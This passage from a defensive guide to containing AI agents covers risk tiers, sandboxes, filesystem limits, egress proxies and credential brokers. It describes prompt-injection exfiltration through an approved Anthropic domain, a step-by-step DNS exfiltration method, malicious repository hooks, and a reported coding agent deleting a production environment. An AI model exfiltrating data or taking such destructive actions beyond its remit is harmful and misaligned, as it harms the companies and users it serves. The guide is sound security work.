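- **Tier 3:** a run can complete such a change, for example by paying money, altering production or contacting a customer, without another decision.

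An agent belongs in the highest tier it fits. The refund agent is in tier 3 because it pays out money unattended. The HR assistant is in tier 2, although a company whose personnel files include medical records might reasonably choose tier 3. The coding agent is in tier 3 as it stands, since it can delete a production database. It would drop to tier 1 in a sandbox that holds one copy of the repository and no cloud login.

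If every control counts towards a lower tier, a team can add an approval step to the refund agent, move it down to tier 2, and then remove the approval because tier 2 doesn't require it. The only controls that count should therefore be the sandbox and capability profile that every covered agent must have. Approvals and spending limits reduce the effective blast radius, but they should not change the tier that made them compulsory. OpenAI recommends using the effective blast radius to prioritise deployments, and it works well for deciding which agent to fix first.

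A reported outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 shows what can happen when an agent makes changes without a second decision. According to Reuters, the Financial Times cited people familiar with the matter as saying that engineers had let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers. Amazon confirms a brief interruption to one cost-management service in one region, but attributes it to user error, specifically a misconfigured role. The Decoder quotes the company as calling the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence".

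What the agent did remains disputed, because Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in clearing it, while the newspaper's sources are unnamed. On either account, the permissions allowed the damaging change. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which limits what one engineer or agent can do alone.

A company can also rank its agents by how it adopts them. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (2026) describes such a scheme from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. The ranks run from tools that staff use without approval to custom agents built in-house, and the scheme compares an agent's rank with how well the company governs it. This can reveal agents with too little oversight for their rank, but the rank is a poor measure of the harm an agent could do, since an in-house agent that reads out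 the canteen menu would rank above a bought-in agent that pays refunds.

Agent Baseline's software factory design instead sorts agents by autonomy. Autonomy matters, but it isn't the only source of risk, since the HR assistant can disclose the whole payroll even though a person starts every conversation with it. The design requires a sandbox at every autonomy level, which supports requiring one even in tier 1.

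Tiers also go out of date. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, a company reviews a procurement agent's permissions only at deployment, and other agents gradually come to trust all of the agent's output. OpenAI recommends reviewing an agent again whenever it gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment.

### Which controls to add first

A tier indicates how strict the controls should be but not which controls to build first. Huszcza argues that the order depends on the kind of agent, and distinguishes developer coding agents, internal agents that many employees share, and production agents that act on customers and transactions.

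For coding agents, he would start with isolation and capability profiles. He calls an inventory "the wrong first move" because a register achieves nothing if the agent runs on a machine that enforces no limits. That seems to contradict the four steps above, but he also warns against writing a profile without checking what the agent uses. If the profile is too broad, the agent starts making plans that rely on access it never needed. If it is too narrow, developers click "Always allow" until the profile no longer restricts the agent. A company can sandbox the coding agents it already knows about immediately and correct their profiles as it learns more about what they use.

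For shared agents, he would start with delegated authority, so each request carries the identity of the person who made it and only the access needed for that task. For production agents, he would start with controls for stopping the agent and validating its results.

Ending the refund agent's process is not enough to stop it, because its payment credential may remain valid and queued emails may start new runs. The company also needs to know in advance who will handle refunds by hand. Results need validation because a payment can go through successfully and still be wrong. Huszcza would check the proposed result of an irreversible action before it becomes final.

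His order for production agents seems incomplete. An unattended agent needs an enforced limit on total harm at least as urgently as a stop button, which is of little use if nobody is there to press it. His emphasis on validation also suits his employer, Snyk, which sells testing. He supports the three categories with Snyk's observations and discussions at Black Hat, not incident figures, and says that version 1.0 of the Agent Baseline doesn't contain these categories. They are a sensible starting order, but an agent can fit more than one.

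### The confused deputy, and whether a sandbox helps

Of shared agents Huszcza writes, "Sandboxing does almost nothing here". His reason is the *confused deputy*, a program that has legitimate authority and uses it for the wrong person. The term dates from 1988, when Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The University of Texas at Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, breaks the problem down:

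1. The compiler may write to the system's billing file, because it records how much computing time each user consumes. Ordinary users may not.
2. The compiler also lets users choose a file for debugging output.
3. A user chooses the billing file.
4. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write there. It may, so the compiler overwrites the billing records.

The HR assistant can fail in the same way. Bob asks what Alice earned last year and says he needs it for a budget. The assistant queries the personnel database through its service account, which is allowed to read Alice's record, so Bob gets the figure. The database has no information that the request came from Bob. An instruction to discuss only the employee's own record might work most of the time, but it depends on the model following it. If the database checks Bob's rights instead of the service account's, it refuses the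 request whatever the assistant does.

A sandbox would not have stopped Bob, because the assistant used only connections it needs for its work and no code escaped. Huszcza is right about this. A company could comply fully with the sandboxing clause and still have an assistant that reveals salaries to anyone who asks.

Sandboxing can still protect some shared agents. Docker describes a support agent that opens a ticket whose attachment contains hidden instructions to query the customer database and send the results to an outside address. The agent may well follow them, but a network rule at the edge of its sandbox blocks the transfer. If the HR assistant could also run code, say to build a spreadsheet, a fresh sandbox for each request would keep Alice's files out of Bob's session.

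Examples from Anthropic, OpenAI, Red Hat and Amazon support the claim that a sandbox belongs around the tools that execute code and adds little around the model. In these examples, collected in an article by the release-software vendor Octopus Deploy, the tools work inside sandboxes while the model runs elsewhere. Red Hat recommends this arrangement for platforms that serve several customers. Octopus Deploy goes further than the examples support when it argues that "sandbox" means little for shared agents because the model only produces text and companies can secure the tools it calls like other web services.

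For a tier 2 agent, delegated authority should usually come first. The sandbox is still necessary, and it matters more once the agent can run code or contact the outside world.

### Who is responsible for which control

The owner in the register may not operate all the controls. OpenAI divides responsibility according to who runs the agent.

| Responsibility | Company runs the agent | Provider runs the agent | Each runs part of it |
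|---|---|---|---|
| Model service and the data sent to it | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Isolation of the agent's code | Company | Provider, including separation between customers | Whoever operates the environment where the code runs |
| Credentials | Company | Provider protects those it stores or issues; company limits what they permit | Each protects what it stores; company limits what they permit |
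| Who may use the agent, on which data, and when it needs approval | Company | Company | Company |

The company is responsible for containing the coding agent even though its model runs on a provider's servers. The company must isolate the laptop, but file contents and command results may still leave it as part of the prompt. If a provider hosts the HR assistant, that provider must keep other customers out of the company's records. The company must still keep Bob out of Alice's record, because it chose to connect the assistant through one service account with access to everything.

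Suppose the refund agent runs on a provider's platform but pays through a gateway on the company's own servers. OpenAI says such a gateway does not become the provider's responsibility just because a remote agent sends the request. The company must therefore enforce the refund limit at the gateway.

OpenAI's guide makes whoever deploys the agent responsible for the outcome, which benefits OpenAI as a provider. A customer can negotiate a different division of liability, but it still needs evidence from the provider about controls it cannot inspect. For each control, the register should name an employee who either operates it or obtains that evidence. If a provider cannot show whether the sandbox started for a given run, the deployment fails point 4 of the policy clause and needs an exception.

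## Minimum controls on files, processes and isolation

Whoever operates an agent's environment must limit which files the agent can read and change there, and which processes it can start. The sandboxing guidance from NVIDIA's security testers, which NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page dates to 30 January 2026, is a good starting point because it links its controls to specific attacks. Besides its three mandatory controls on network connections, writes outside the workspace and configuration files, NVIDIA recommends six others:

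- block reads outside the workspace
- put the whole development tool, and everything it starts, inside the sandbox
- give the sandbox its own kernel
- ask the user again each time an action would break the isolation rules
- supply only the secrets that the current task needs
- clear or replace the environment regularly

A containment baseline should require every covered agent to have all of these controls except a separate kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs use it to access files, memory and devices. Whether a sandbox needs its own kernel depends on what code it runs and what else is on the machine.

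### Why the operating system must enforce the limits

A harness can check each tool call before executing it and refuse some, such as a command that edits the developer's home folder. NVIDIA considers these checks insufficient. The parser agent could write a test script and run it with an approved command. Once the script runs as a separate process, the harness can't control what it does. A rule enforced by the operating system would still apply to the script, because it covers every process in the sandbox, however it started.

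Blocking commands by name has a similar weakness, since hostile code can rename or rewrite a forbidden program. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe a Linux sandbox they built that can inspect each program's name and arguments before it runs. Because of this weakness, they use that information only to log events or tighten other limits.

The component that enforces the limits also needs privileges that the agent lacks. In all four assistants that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controlled file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming messages. An attacker who took over the message-processing code could therefore probably switch off the file checks.

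### Writing outside the workspace

> No process that the agent starts may write outside the folder assigned to its task.

This rule stops an attacker from turning a file write into code that runs later. Suppose a planted instruction makes the parser agent add a line to `~/.zshrc`, a file of commands that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The line would then run outside the sandbox with all his permissions. NVIDIA also warns of changes to `~/.gitconfig` that redirect data to an attacker, and of fake copies of common programs such as `python`.

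NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which draws on six months of security tests, reports that tools for reading and writing files often gave unexpected ways to run code. If an attacker uses such a tool to alter a file that another process later executes, the attack works even when the agent has no command line.

The rule can fail because of a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. A link inside the workspace may point outside it, and a sandbox that checks the path before following the link will allow the write. Anthropic says the sandbox must follow the link before checking where it leads. An administrator can also undo the rule by giving the sandbox write access to a host folder from which another program runs files.

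Approvals are another weak point. If a product remembers that a user once allowed a harmless change to `~/.zshrc`, a later injected instruction can use the same permission. NVIDIA therefore wants a new approval every time, and arranges access in four steps:

1. A central denylist blocks critical files outside the workspace, and no user can override it.
2. The agent may read and write freely in the workspace, except for configuration files.
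3. An allowlist permits particular operations that a task needs.
4. Everything else requires the user's approval in each case.

NVIDIA's example for the third step is letting the agent read an SSH key for the code host. A baseline should not copy this example, because it gives the agent a long-lived secret, which NVIDIA advises against. An unattended agent has nobody to ask for approval, so its sandbox should refuse everything in the fourth step.

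### Changing configuration files

> The agent may not change any file that configures an agent or development tool, even inside the workspace, and no approval may override this.

These files include instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and the files that define hooks or the commands that start MCP servers. Hooks are commands a tool runs automatically at certain moments. A hook that a hijacked parser agent adds to the repository can affect every colleague who clones it. NVIDIA points out that hooks often run outside the sandbox. Developers who want to change one of these files have to edit it themselves.

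No list of protected files will be complete. The parser's build script also runs on other people's machines, and so do the automated jobs that start when someone uploads code. The agent can't be useful if every file that might run is read-only, so someone has to check its changes to such files when they leave the sandbox.

In *Tracekit Box*, Ghosh (2026) describes a system he developed that runs each job in its own microVM and returns the agent's changes as a patch. A separate program on the host decides whether to accept each file in the patch before any reaches the developer's copy, and sensitive files need explicit consent. The program can block a change to an automated job, but it does not check whether a parser fix is correct.

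#### Settings that ran before the user trusted the project

A ban on writing configuration files doesn't help against those that arrive with a repository. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers and users reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic. Three of them let code run before the user had agreed to anything. The simplest worked like this:

1. An attacker adds a settings file that defines a hook to a repository.
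2. A developer clones the repository to review a change and opens it in Claude Code.
3. Claude Code reads the project's settings as it starts, and the hook runs.
4. Claude Code asks the developer whether he trusts the folder.

In the other two cases, software also processed input from a folder before the user had trusted it. Anthropic fixed all three by making the software wait for the user's consent before reading or executing a project's settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet.

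A baseline should require this order, but the trust prompt is a fairly weak safeguard because a developer who has just cloned a repository to review it has good reason to click "yes". Starting the sandbox before the tool opens the project is safer, because a hook that runs too early still can't reach the home folder. Unattended agents should use centrally approved settings and ignore those in the project.

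### Reading files

> A process in the sandbox may read only the workspace and the system files it needs to run.

This rule protects credentials like those stolen in Anthropic's phishing exercise, and it also prevents a hijacked agent from searching the machine for material that could help a later attack.

Developers' tools may need some personal settings files to work properly. NVIDIA suggests letting the sandbox read these files while it starts and blocking access afterwards. The agent can then work with the developer's usual settings without being able to browse the home folder.

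The rule fails when the secrets are in the workspace, for example in a `.env` file with access tokens. Ghosh's system copies the repository into the microVM but leaves out the repository's history folder and files whose names suggest credentials, such as `.env` and `.pem` files. A filter based on names will miss passwords typed into ordinary source files, so teams still have to remove those from their code.

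### Which processes belong inside the sandbox

> The file, process and network limits apply to everything the agent or its harness starts, including hooks, MCP start-up scripts, scripts supplied with skills, and any processes these create.

Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that extend an agent. Point 1 of the policy clause already covers the processes they run, because many products sandbox only shell commands. An attacker who can't get past the sandbox may use a hook, a local MCP server or a file-editing tool instead. For instance, a malicious package could change the start-up command of an MCP server, which the harness would later run.

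NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the entire development tool and, where possible, running its parts under a separate user account. This control commonly fails when someone adds a tool after setting up the sandbox. For example, a developer may connect a local MCP server that needs a database on his laptop, find that it doesn't work inside the sandbox, and move it out. The agent then has a route to the host that the capability profile does not list.

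### Five ways to isolate an agent

Isolation technologies differ mainly in what separates the agent's code from the host's kernel, where a serious bug can give an attacker control of the whole machine. The usual order from weakest to strongest is an operating-system sandbox, a container, a container with an intercepting kernel, a microVM and a full virtual machine.

The start-up times below are approximate figures from Wang and Zheng. Their own sandbox starts in about 6 milliseconds, so they have an interest in showing how slow the alternatives are.

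| Technology | What the boundary relies on | Start-up | Main compatibility cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox, such as Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Rules that the host's kernel applies to ordinary processes | 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Low, since the agent uses the tools already on the machine |
| Container | The host's kernel, which gives each container its own view of files, processes and network | 300 ms (Docker without administrator rights) | Someone must build and maintain an image with the right tools |
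| Container with an intercepting kernel, such as gVisor | A program that handles most requests in place of the host's kernel | 200 ms | Some kernel functions are missing, and build tools may run more slowly |
| MicroVM, such as Firecracker | A separate small kernel on virtual hardware | 100 ms | The host must support virtualisation, and the agent cannot easily use the host's programs |
| Full virtual machine | A separate complete operating system on virtual hardware | No figure, but it needs a full system boot | As for a microVM, with more memory and upkeep |

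An operating-system sandbox and a container both share the host's kernel, so neither offers much protection if that kernel has a bug the agent's code can exploit. Wang and Zheng explicitly exclude such bugs from what their sandbox protects against. A container may not always be the stronger of the two, and *SideKernel* (2026) argues that how macOS Seatbelt compares with technologies that have a separate kernel depends on the expected attacker.

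gVisor's speed penalty depends on the work. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds when an agent opens a network connection. The model itself takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so nobody would notice. A large software build makes far more requests to the kernel and may suffer more. Programs that need kernel functions gVisor lacks, such as the fast file interface `io_uring`, have to do without them or fail.

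Firecracker starts faster than Docker in these figures, so start-up time is a poor reason to avoid microVMs. Preparing the environment can take much longer than starting it. Ghosh's automated test took 28.5 seconds to download an image, start a microVM and run its checks. Access to the host is a harder problem to solve. According to *ClawLess* (2026), the hardware boundary hinders tasks that involve the host environment, such as controlling a program on the user's desktop.

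A microVM may be at least as hard to escape as a full virtual machine. Both rely on virtualisation hardware, and Firecracker, which runs microVMs, deliberately offers fewer virtual devices for an attacker to exploit.

#### When a baseline should require each one

The choice of boundary should depend on who could have written the code that runs in the sandbox and what an attacker would gain by taking over the host, not only on the agent's tier. For example, the refund agent is in tier 3, but a microVM adds little if the agent only calls a payment service and never runs code.

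| Situation | Minimum boundary |
|---|---|
| A developer supervises an agent on his own machine, and it runs the company's own code | Operating-system sandbox |
| An agent runs the company's code on a temporary server that holds no other data or credentials | Container without administrator privileges |
| One server runs agent code for several employees | gVisor, or a microVM if their tools do not work in gVisor |
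| An unattended agent runs code from outsiders or installs new packages, and its host holds other valuable data | MicroVM |
| A desktop agent runs code for people who cannot judge its commands | Full virtual machine, or a microVM if the platform supports one |

These minimums are weaker than NVIDIA's recommendation to give every sandbox its own kernel. A company that can supply microVMs to all its developers should do so. For other companies, the table requires the stronger boundaries only where hostile code is more likely or an escape would do more harm.

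### What a comparison of five products found

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products that isolate AI-written code. They ran them on the same Linux server with default settings and examined six properties:

- how much of the kernel an attacker can reach
- what the sandbox reveals about the host
- whether an operator can add further protections
- how many vulnerabilities are public
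- how quickly the product adopts security fixes
- whether the developers continuously test the isolation software with malformed input, a method known as fuzzing

The table shows four of these. The vulnerability counts cover the 24 months to May 2026 and include flaws that could allow an escape but for which nobody has published a complete attack.

| Product and technology | Risky kernel functions within reach, of 14 | Host details revealed, of 28 | Public escape flaws | Version of the isolation software |
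|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor (intercepting kernel) | 5 | 2 | 0 | Current |
| E2B, self-hosted (microVM) | 7 | 0 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox (microVM) | 11 | 0 | 0, but with little public testing | Updated every 1 to 3 months |
| Arrakis (microVM) | 12 | 1 | 1 | Unchanged for at least 471 days |
| Daytona (container) | 11 | 10 | 4 | Current |

Daytona and microsandbox both score 11 for kernel functions, but the scores aren't equivalent. Daytona's code reaches the host's kernel directly. In microsandbox the functions belong to the microVM's own kernel, so an attacker who exploits one still has to escape from the microVM.

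The host's kernel also has most of the known bugs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 published Linux kernel vulnerabilities over the two years, compared with 11 across all five isolation engines. Many of the kernel bugs won't affect a given server, but a container is exposed to every one that an ordinary program can trigger. This is the study's best argument for a separate or intercepting kernel.

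A product built on strong isolation technology can still be weak if nobody updates it. Arrakis had missed 12 releases of its isolation software, including fixes for two serious flaws. The default version of self-hosted E2B had gone at least 44 days without a fix for a possible escape, and customers of E2B's hosted service could not check which version they were using. Daytona received its fixes promptly, but it runs containers in privileged mode, which turns off several of the kernel's protections. Its operators could not add five of the seven extra protections without changing the product's source code.

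Only gVisor met the study's escape-resistance criteria without reservations, partly because of its continuous public fuzzing. microsandbox's isolation engine had no published vulnerabilities, but it had no public fuzzing or academic study either, so serious bugs may have gone unnoticed.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov chose not to combine the results into one ranking, and they did not try to break out of any product. They assumed that one organisation runs all the code on its own servers, so a company that wants to keep several customers apart on one server needs other evidence. The product versions date from May 2026, and the products may have changed since.

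Arrakis, with its old version, would have met a baseline that only requires a microVM. The baseline should also set a deadline for installing security fixes, such as 14 days, and forbid privileged containers. If a provider won't disclose which version it runs, the company should ask it for evidence that it meets the deadline.

### Why Anthropic uses three different designs

Anthropic isolates its products differently because their code runs in different places and their users differ in how well they can supervise it.

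The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container whose files last for one session. The code cannot access the user's computer, so Anthropic's main task is to protect its own systems and isolate customers from one another. The design also makes the agent less useful, because it has no lasting workspace and cannot open the user's files.

Claude Code needs access to the developer's files and command line. At first it could read files freely but asked for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Developers approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up, although Anthropic had assumed they could judge them. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent can mostly work inside it without asking, and permission requests fell by 84%.

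Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for general office work. Its users may not know what a shell command does, so asking them to approve one offers little protection. Anthropic ran the first version in a full virtual machine, using the virtualisation software of macOS or Windows. The agent could see only two folders on the computer, the one the user had chosen and a `.claude` settings folder. Credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. Users can now also make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them.

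#### Moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine

In Cowork's first version, the agent loop, which sends messages to the model and executes its tool calls, also ran inside the virtual machine. This had a security advantage over Claude Code because no process outside the virtual machine could let a command run without the sandbox. Claude Code has such an outside process, and it may allow this after a persuasive injected prompt or a careless click.

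Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails now, Claude can still respond and help the user find the problem. Anthropic says the change had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections the agent's code can use. That seems reasonable as long as all of that code runs there. A flaw in the loop could do more harm than before, because the loop now runs directly on the user's computer.

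Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, which weakens containment more. Servers inside the virtual machine had been difficult to audit and sometimes broke when it was updated. Others could never have run there because they needed access to programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic treats local MCP servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to allow. Under point 1 of the policy clause above, a company would have to disable these servers, sandbox them separately or record an exception.

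Virtual machines also make monitoring harder. The security software that many companies install on employees' computers cannot inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these do not replace live monitoring.

Across its products, Anthropic found that established isolation software held up while components it had written itself, including a network proxy, failed. A company writing a baseline should therefore prefer a widely used sandbox to one it builds itself, even if its own would fit its systems better.

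### Limits on computing resources

> Every sandbox must have enforced limits on memory, processor use, number of processes and running time.

Without such limits, a faulty test that keeps starting new processes can bring down the machine, and attackers can write code to do the same. A time limit also gives a hijacked agent less time to try different attacks. The Agent Baseline's control CON-03 mentions computing power, duration and process count, but leaves each organisation to set the numbers. For the parser agent, a team could measure a few normal runs and set the limits at perhaps twice what those runs use.

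A process limit may be too high to help. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test, gVisor's default set-up allowed 76,946 processes. Daytona offered no setting for the number of processes.

A baseline should require kernel-enforced resource limits wherever an agent may run outsiders' code. Wang and Zheng's sandbox counts the memory and processes a program requests, without using cgroups, the Linux kernel's own resource controls. They consider this adequate for code that uses too much by accident, but say cgroups are stronger against code that deliberately tries to use up the machine's resources.

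### Disposing of the environment

> The platform must destroy or reset the environment after each task, and nothing may pass to the next task without a check.

Old environments accumulate source code, downloaded tools and cached credentials. An attacker who hijacks one task may then find secrets left by earlier ones. Leftovers can also cause problems without an attacker, for example when one job installs a different version of a library and the next job's tests fail.

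NVIDIA accepts either a new environment for each task or a regular reset, such as once a week for virtual machines. A weekly reset lets several days of material build up, so it suits a single developer's workspace better than a service that handles many people's requests.

Familusi and colleagues recommend keeping a pool of prepared environments so that developers don't have to wait for a new one to be created. The platform assigns an environment to a task, saves a snapshot if someone may need to investigate or resume the work, and then destroys the environment. In Ghosh's system, the operating system's files are read-only, and changes outside the workspace exist only in memory, so they disappear when the microVM stops.

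Destroying the sandbox doesn't remove harmful material from files the company keeps on purpose. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in an agent's memory, a `CLAUDE.md` file or a shared workspace will load again at the next start. Snapshots may also contain secrets or customer data, so they need restricted access and a deletion date. For the parser agent, only the draft pull request, the run's logs and any snapshot needed for an investigation should outlast the task.

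## Minimum controls on network access, credentials and tools

A sandboxed agent still needs a few outside connections. The parser agent has to reach its model, download packages and open a pull request, and a hijacked agent can misuse each of these. A baseline must also limit where an agent can send data, which credentials it can use and which tools it can call.

### Denying network access by default

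> Code in the sandbox may contact only the destinations in its capability profile. This limit covers every protocol, including name lookups, and the platform must enforce it outside the sandbox.

Egress control restricts which outside destinations the code in a sandbox may contact. Usually, a proxy on the host relays the sandbox's network traffic and checks each request against an allowlist. OSTechNix describes this arrangement in Docker Sandboxes. The host must also drop all traffic that does not go through the proxy. Some set-ups rely only on a setting inside the sandbox that directs programs to the proxy, which a hostile program can ignore.

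A web proxy alone leaves name lookups open. Before a program can contact a website, it asks a DNS server for the site's numerical address. An attacker who owns a domain can use these questions to receive data:

1. The hijacked agent encodes a secret as letters and digits and puts it in front of the attacker's domain, as in `mzxw6ytb.attacker.example`.
2. It looks up that name.
3. The company's DNS server doesn't know the answer, so it forwards the question to the attacker's server.
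4. The attacker reads the secret from the question, although the agent never opened a web page.

DNS is slow for large files but fast enough for credentials. An Amazon secret key has 40 characters, which become 40 × 8 / 5 = 64 characters in an encoding that carries five bits per character. A DNS name can hold about 250 characters, so one lookup can carry the whole key.

Until version 0.33.0, Docker Sandboxes applied its allowlist to web traffic, but its DNS server forwarded queries for any name, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), a public vulnerability record based on Docker's data. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes a related flaw in which Docker's software blocked ICMP, the protocol behind the `ping` command, when it created a sandbox's network but did not restore the block after a restart. The sandbox's DNS server should therefore answer only for names in the profile, and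 the platform should reapply every network rule whenever it restarts.

#### Why the list is hard to write

Unlike an ordinary web service, which contacts the same few systems every day, an agent chooses its destinations as it works. Familusi and colleagues point out that an attacker can steer that choice. They add that agents routinely download packages, upload code and call other services, and that a thief would use these same channels.

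Suppose the parser agent traces its bug to an outside library. It may need the library's documentation, its bug tracker and a newer release, each on a different site that isn't on the allowlist. If an administrator permanently allows every site an agent requests, the allowlist will eventually include one that an attacker can use.

Familusi and colleagues would set the network destinations an agent can reach for each task or class of work, and grant extra ones temporarily through a request that the agent cannot approve itself. They also want each refusal to give the reason and the proper way to request access, because a bare "no" encourages the agent to retry or look for a workaround. If an agent ignores these explanations, someone should review the run.

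### What an allowed domain permits

Anthropic learned from an outside researcher's report that files could leave its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, through the company's own approved domain. The allowlist had to include `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork can't reach its model without it. The attack worked like this:

1. The user's shared folder contained a malicious file with hidden instructions and an API key belonging to the attacker. An API key is a password that one program uses to access another.
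2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the folder.
3. It uploaded them through Anthropic's file service, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy saw an approved destination and let the request through.
5. The files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

The sandbox had worked as designed. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but concluded that each entry grants access to every function reachable at that domain.

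The fix was a second proxy that intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the session token issued to the virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, which could have opened another route out of the virtual machine.

Many common allowlist entries have the same weakness.

| Allowed destination | Why the agent needs it | How an attacker could use it | Narrower rule |
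|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | To reach its model | Upload files to the attacker's account | Accept only this run's token |
| Code host | To propose a change | Push private code to the attacker's repository | Allow one repository and only this run's token |
| Public package registry | To install dependencies | Publish a package that contains stolen data | Allow downloads only, from a company mirror |
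| Cloud storage | To fetch test data | Upload files to the attacker's storage | Allow downloads from one named location |

To apply the narrower rules, the proxy has to decrypt each request, check it and encrypt it again. This works only if programs in the sandbox trust the company's certificate. Some programs won't accept it and will need an exception or a replacement. The filtering is practical, and Docker's network policies can already match the path and parameters of a web request.

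Filtering by function can also work for agents that use a browser. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes ceLLMate, which translates web requests into actions and refuses any that its policy doesn't allow. It blocked all 12 simulated injection attacks in a test and added 7 to 15% to response times. Twelve attacks are too few to establish a failure rate, but the delay seems tolerable.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

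Long-lived secrets must not enter the agent's sandbox. A broker outside the sandbox must supply each credential and limit it to one task, one resource and a specified period.

Docker describes s1ngularity, a 2025 attack in which a poisoned software package looked for a coding agent on the victim's machine and, with the agent's permission checks switched off, prompted it to search for credentials. Such a search would find little in a sandbox that holds no long-lived credentials.

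A credential broker lets an agent work without holding such secrets. OpenAI describes an exchange in which a task token, which records who asked for the work and what it covers, buys narrower credentials for particular systems. For the parser agent, the process might run as follows:

1. The developer logs in and starts the task. The platform creates a task token that names the developer, the agent, the run and the purpose.
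2. The broker checks the developer's identity and, separately, that the request comes from the approved agent software in its assigned sandbox.
3. The broker compares the request with the capability profile. It issues a token that can push one branch to the parser repository and open a draft pull request.
4. The proxy attaches the token to requests for that repository. The agent can use the token but never sees it.
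5. The token expires when the task ends or after 60 minutes, whichever comes first.

Many code hosts can't restrict a token to one branch. The repository's own rules must then protect the other branches.

#### Short life or narrow scope

Both limits matter, but they stop different kinds of misuse. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 software images containing decoy keys. In the first round of 100 images, bots tried more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes. At that speed, a 60-minute token would have been stolen and tried long before it expired.

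Expiry would have helped more with the decoy keys for AI services. Bots tested the OpenAI keys and then mostly left them alone for weeks, until someone used one key to empty the account in under 24 hours. The researchers suspect that thieves resell tested keys, and a key that expired after an hour would have been useless to a buyer.

Narrow permissions also worked well. In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used them to run up charges. But these thieves were mostly automated and looking for easy money. For an attacker interested in one company's parser, a key that opens only the parser repository might be enough. Familusi and colleagues therefore also recommend tying each token to its authorised holder, so that a stolen copy is useless on its own.

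### A broker that sent keys to the wrong place

In November 2026 Peyton Kennedy, a security researcher at Endor Labs, disclosed a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that could give developers' API keys to an attacker without the keys entering the sandbox. The flaw affected third-party kits, which are packaged agent configurations with their own network and credential settings. Kennedy describes it in *CVE-2026-136998*. Endor Labs sells application security software, but the press reports agree with her on the cause.

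When a developer approved a kit, Docker's software recorded which domains could receive the key. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains that later runs checked only whether the developer had approved the service, such as OpenAI, and not the domain. An attacker who controlled a kit update could therefore change the destination to their own server. Docker's proxy would then attach the real key and send it there without asking the developer again.

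The flaw was in code shared by 13 built-in services, including Anthropic, GitHub and OpenAI. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that it affected versions from 0.43.0 until it was fixed in 0.55.0 on 30 November, and that the researcher demonstrated it with a test key. The disclosure did not confirm widespread attacks.

Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations whenever a kit uses a credential, and treats an approval with no destination as missing. Docker had introduced a similar rule for custom secrets on 3 November, four weeks before it did so for built-in services. A baseline should set one rule for all credentials: the broker must check the destination at every use, and a changed destination needs a new approval.

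A company that used third-party kits with an affected version should replace the keys involved. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises developers to do so if they detect suspicious activity, but that condition seems too narrow. The logs recorded an ordinary permitted connection and left out that the proxy had attached a key, so a company might find nothing suspicious even after a theft.

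A centrally fixed list of allowed destinations might have blocked the attacker's server, but only if the kit could not change the list. According to Docker's release notes, a kit's own allowlist could replace the account's network policy in cloud sandboxes until version 0.54.0 if the user specified no network options.

### Why Microsoft moved control outside the model

Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that helps keep online services running, can execute code and change production systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026), two engineers on the product's team, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describe what they changed after a year in production.

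The team already used narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval before changes. But a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still running the system. Long-lived credentials would let the agent work alone, but at a higher risk. The team therefore moved control out of the model and into the runtime, the software environment around it, so that the agent could safely complete more actions on its own. The team kept human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

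The engineers assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, perhaps because of a malicious line in a log. They argue that it can bypass any control inside an environment it can inspect or influence. Microsoft sells this agent and gains if customers trust it to work unsupervised, but Anthropic also decided, after its own incidents, to contain the environment first and then work on the model's behaviour.

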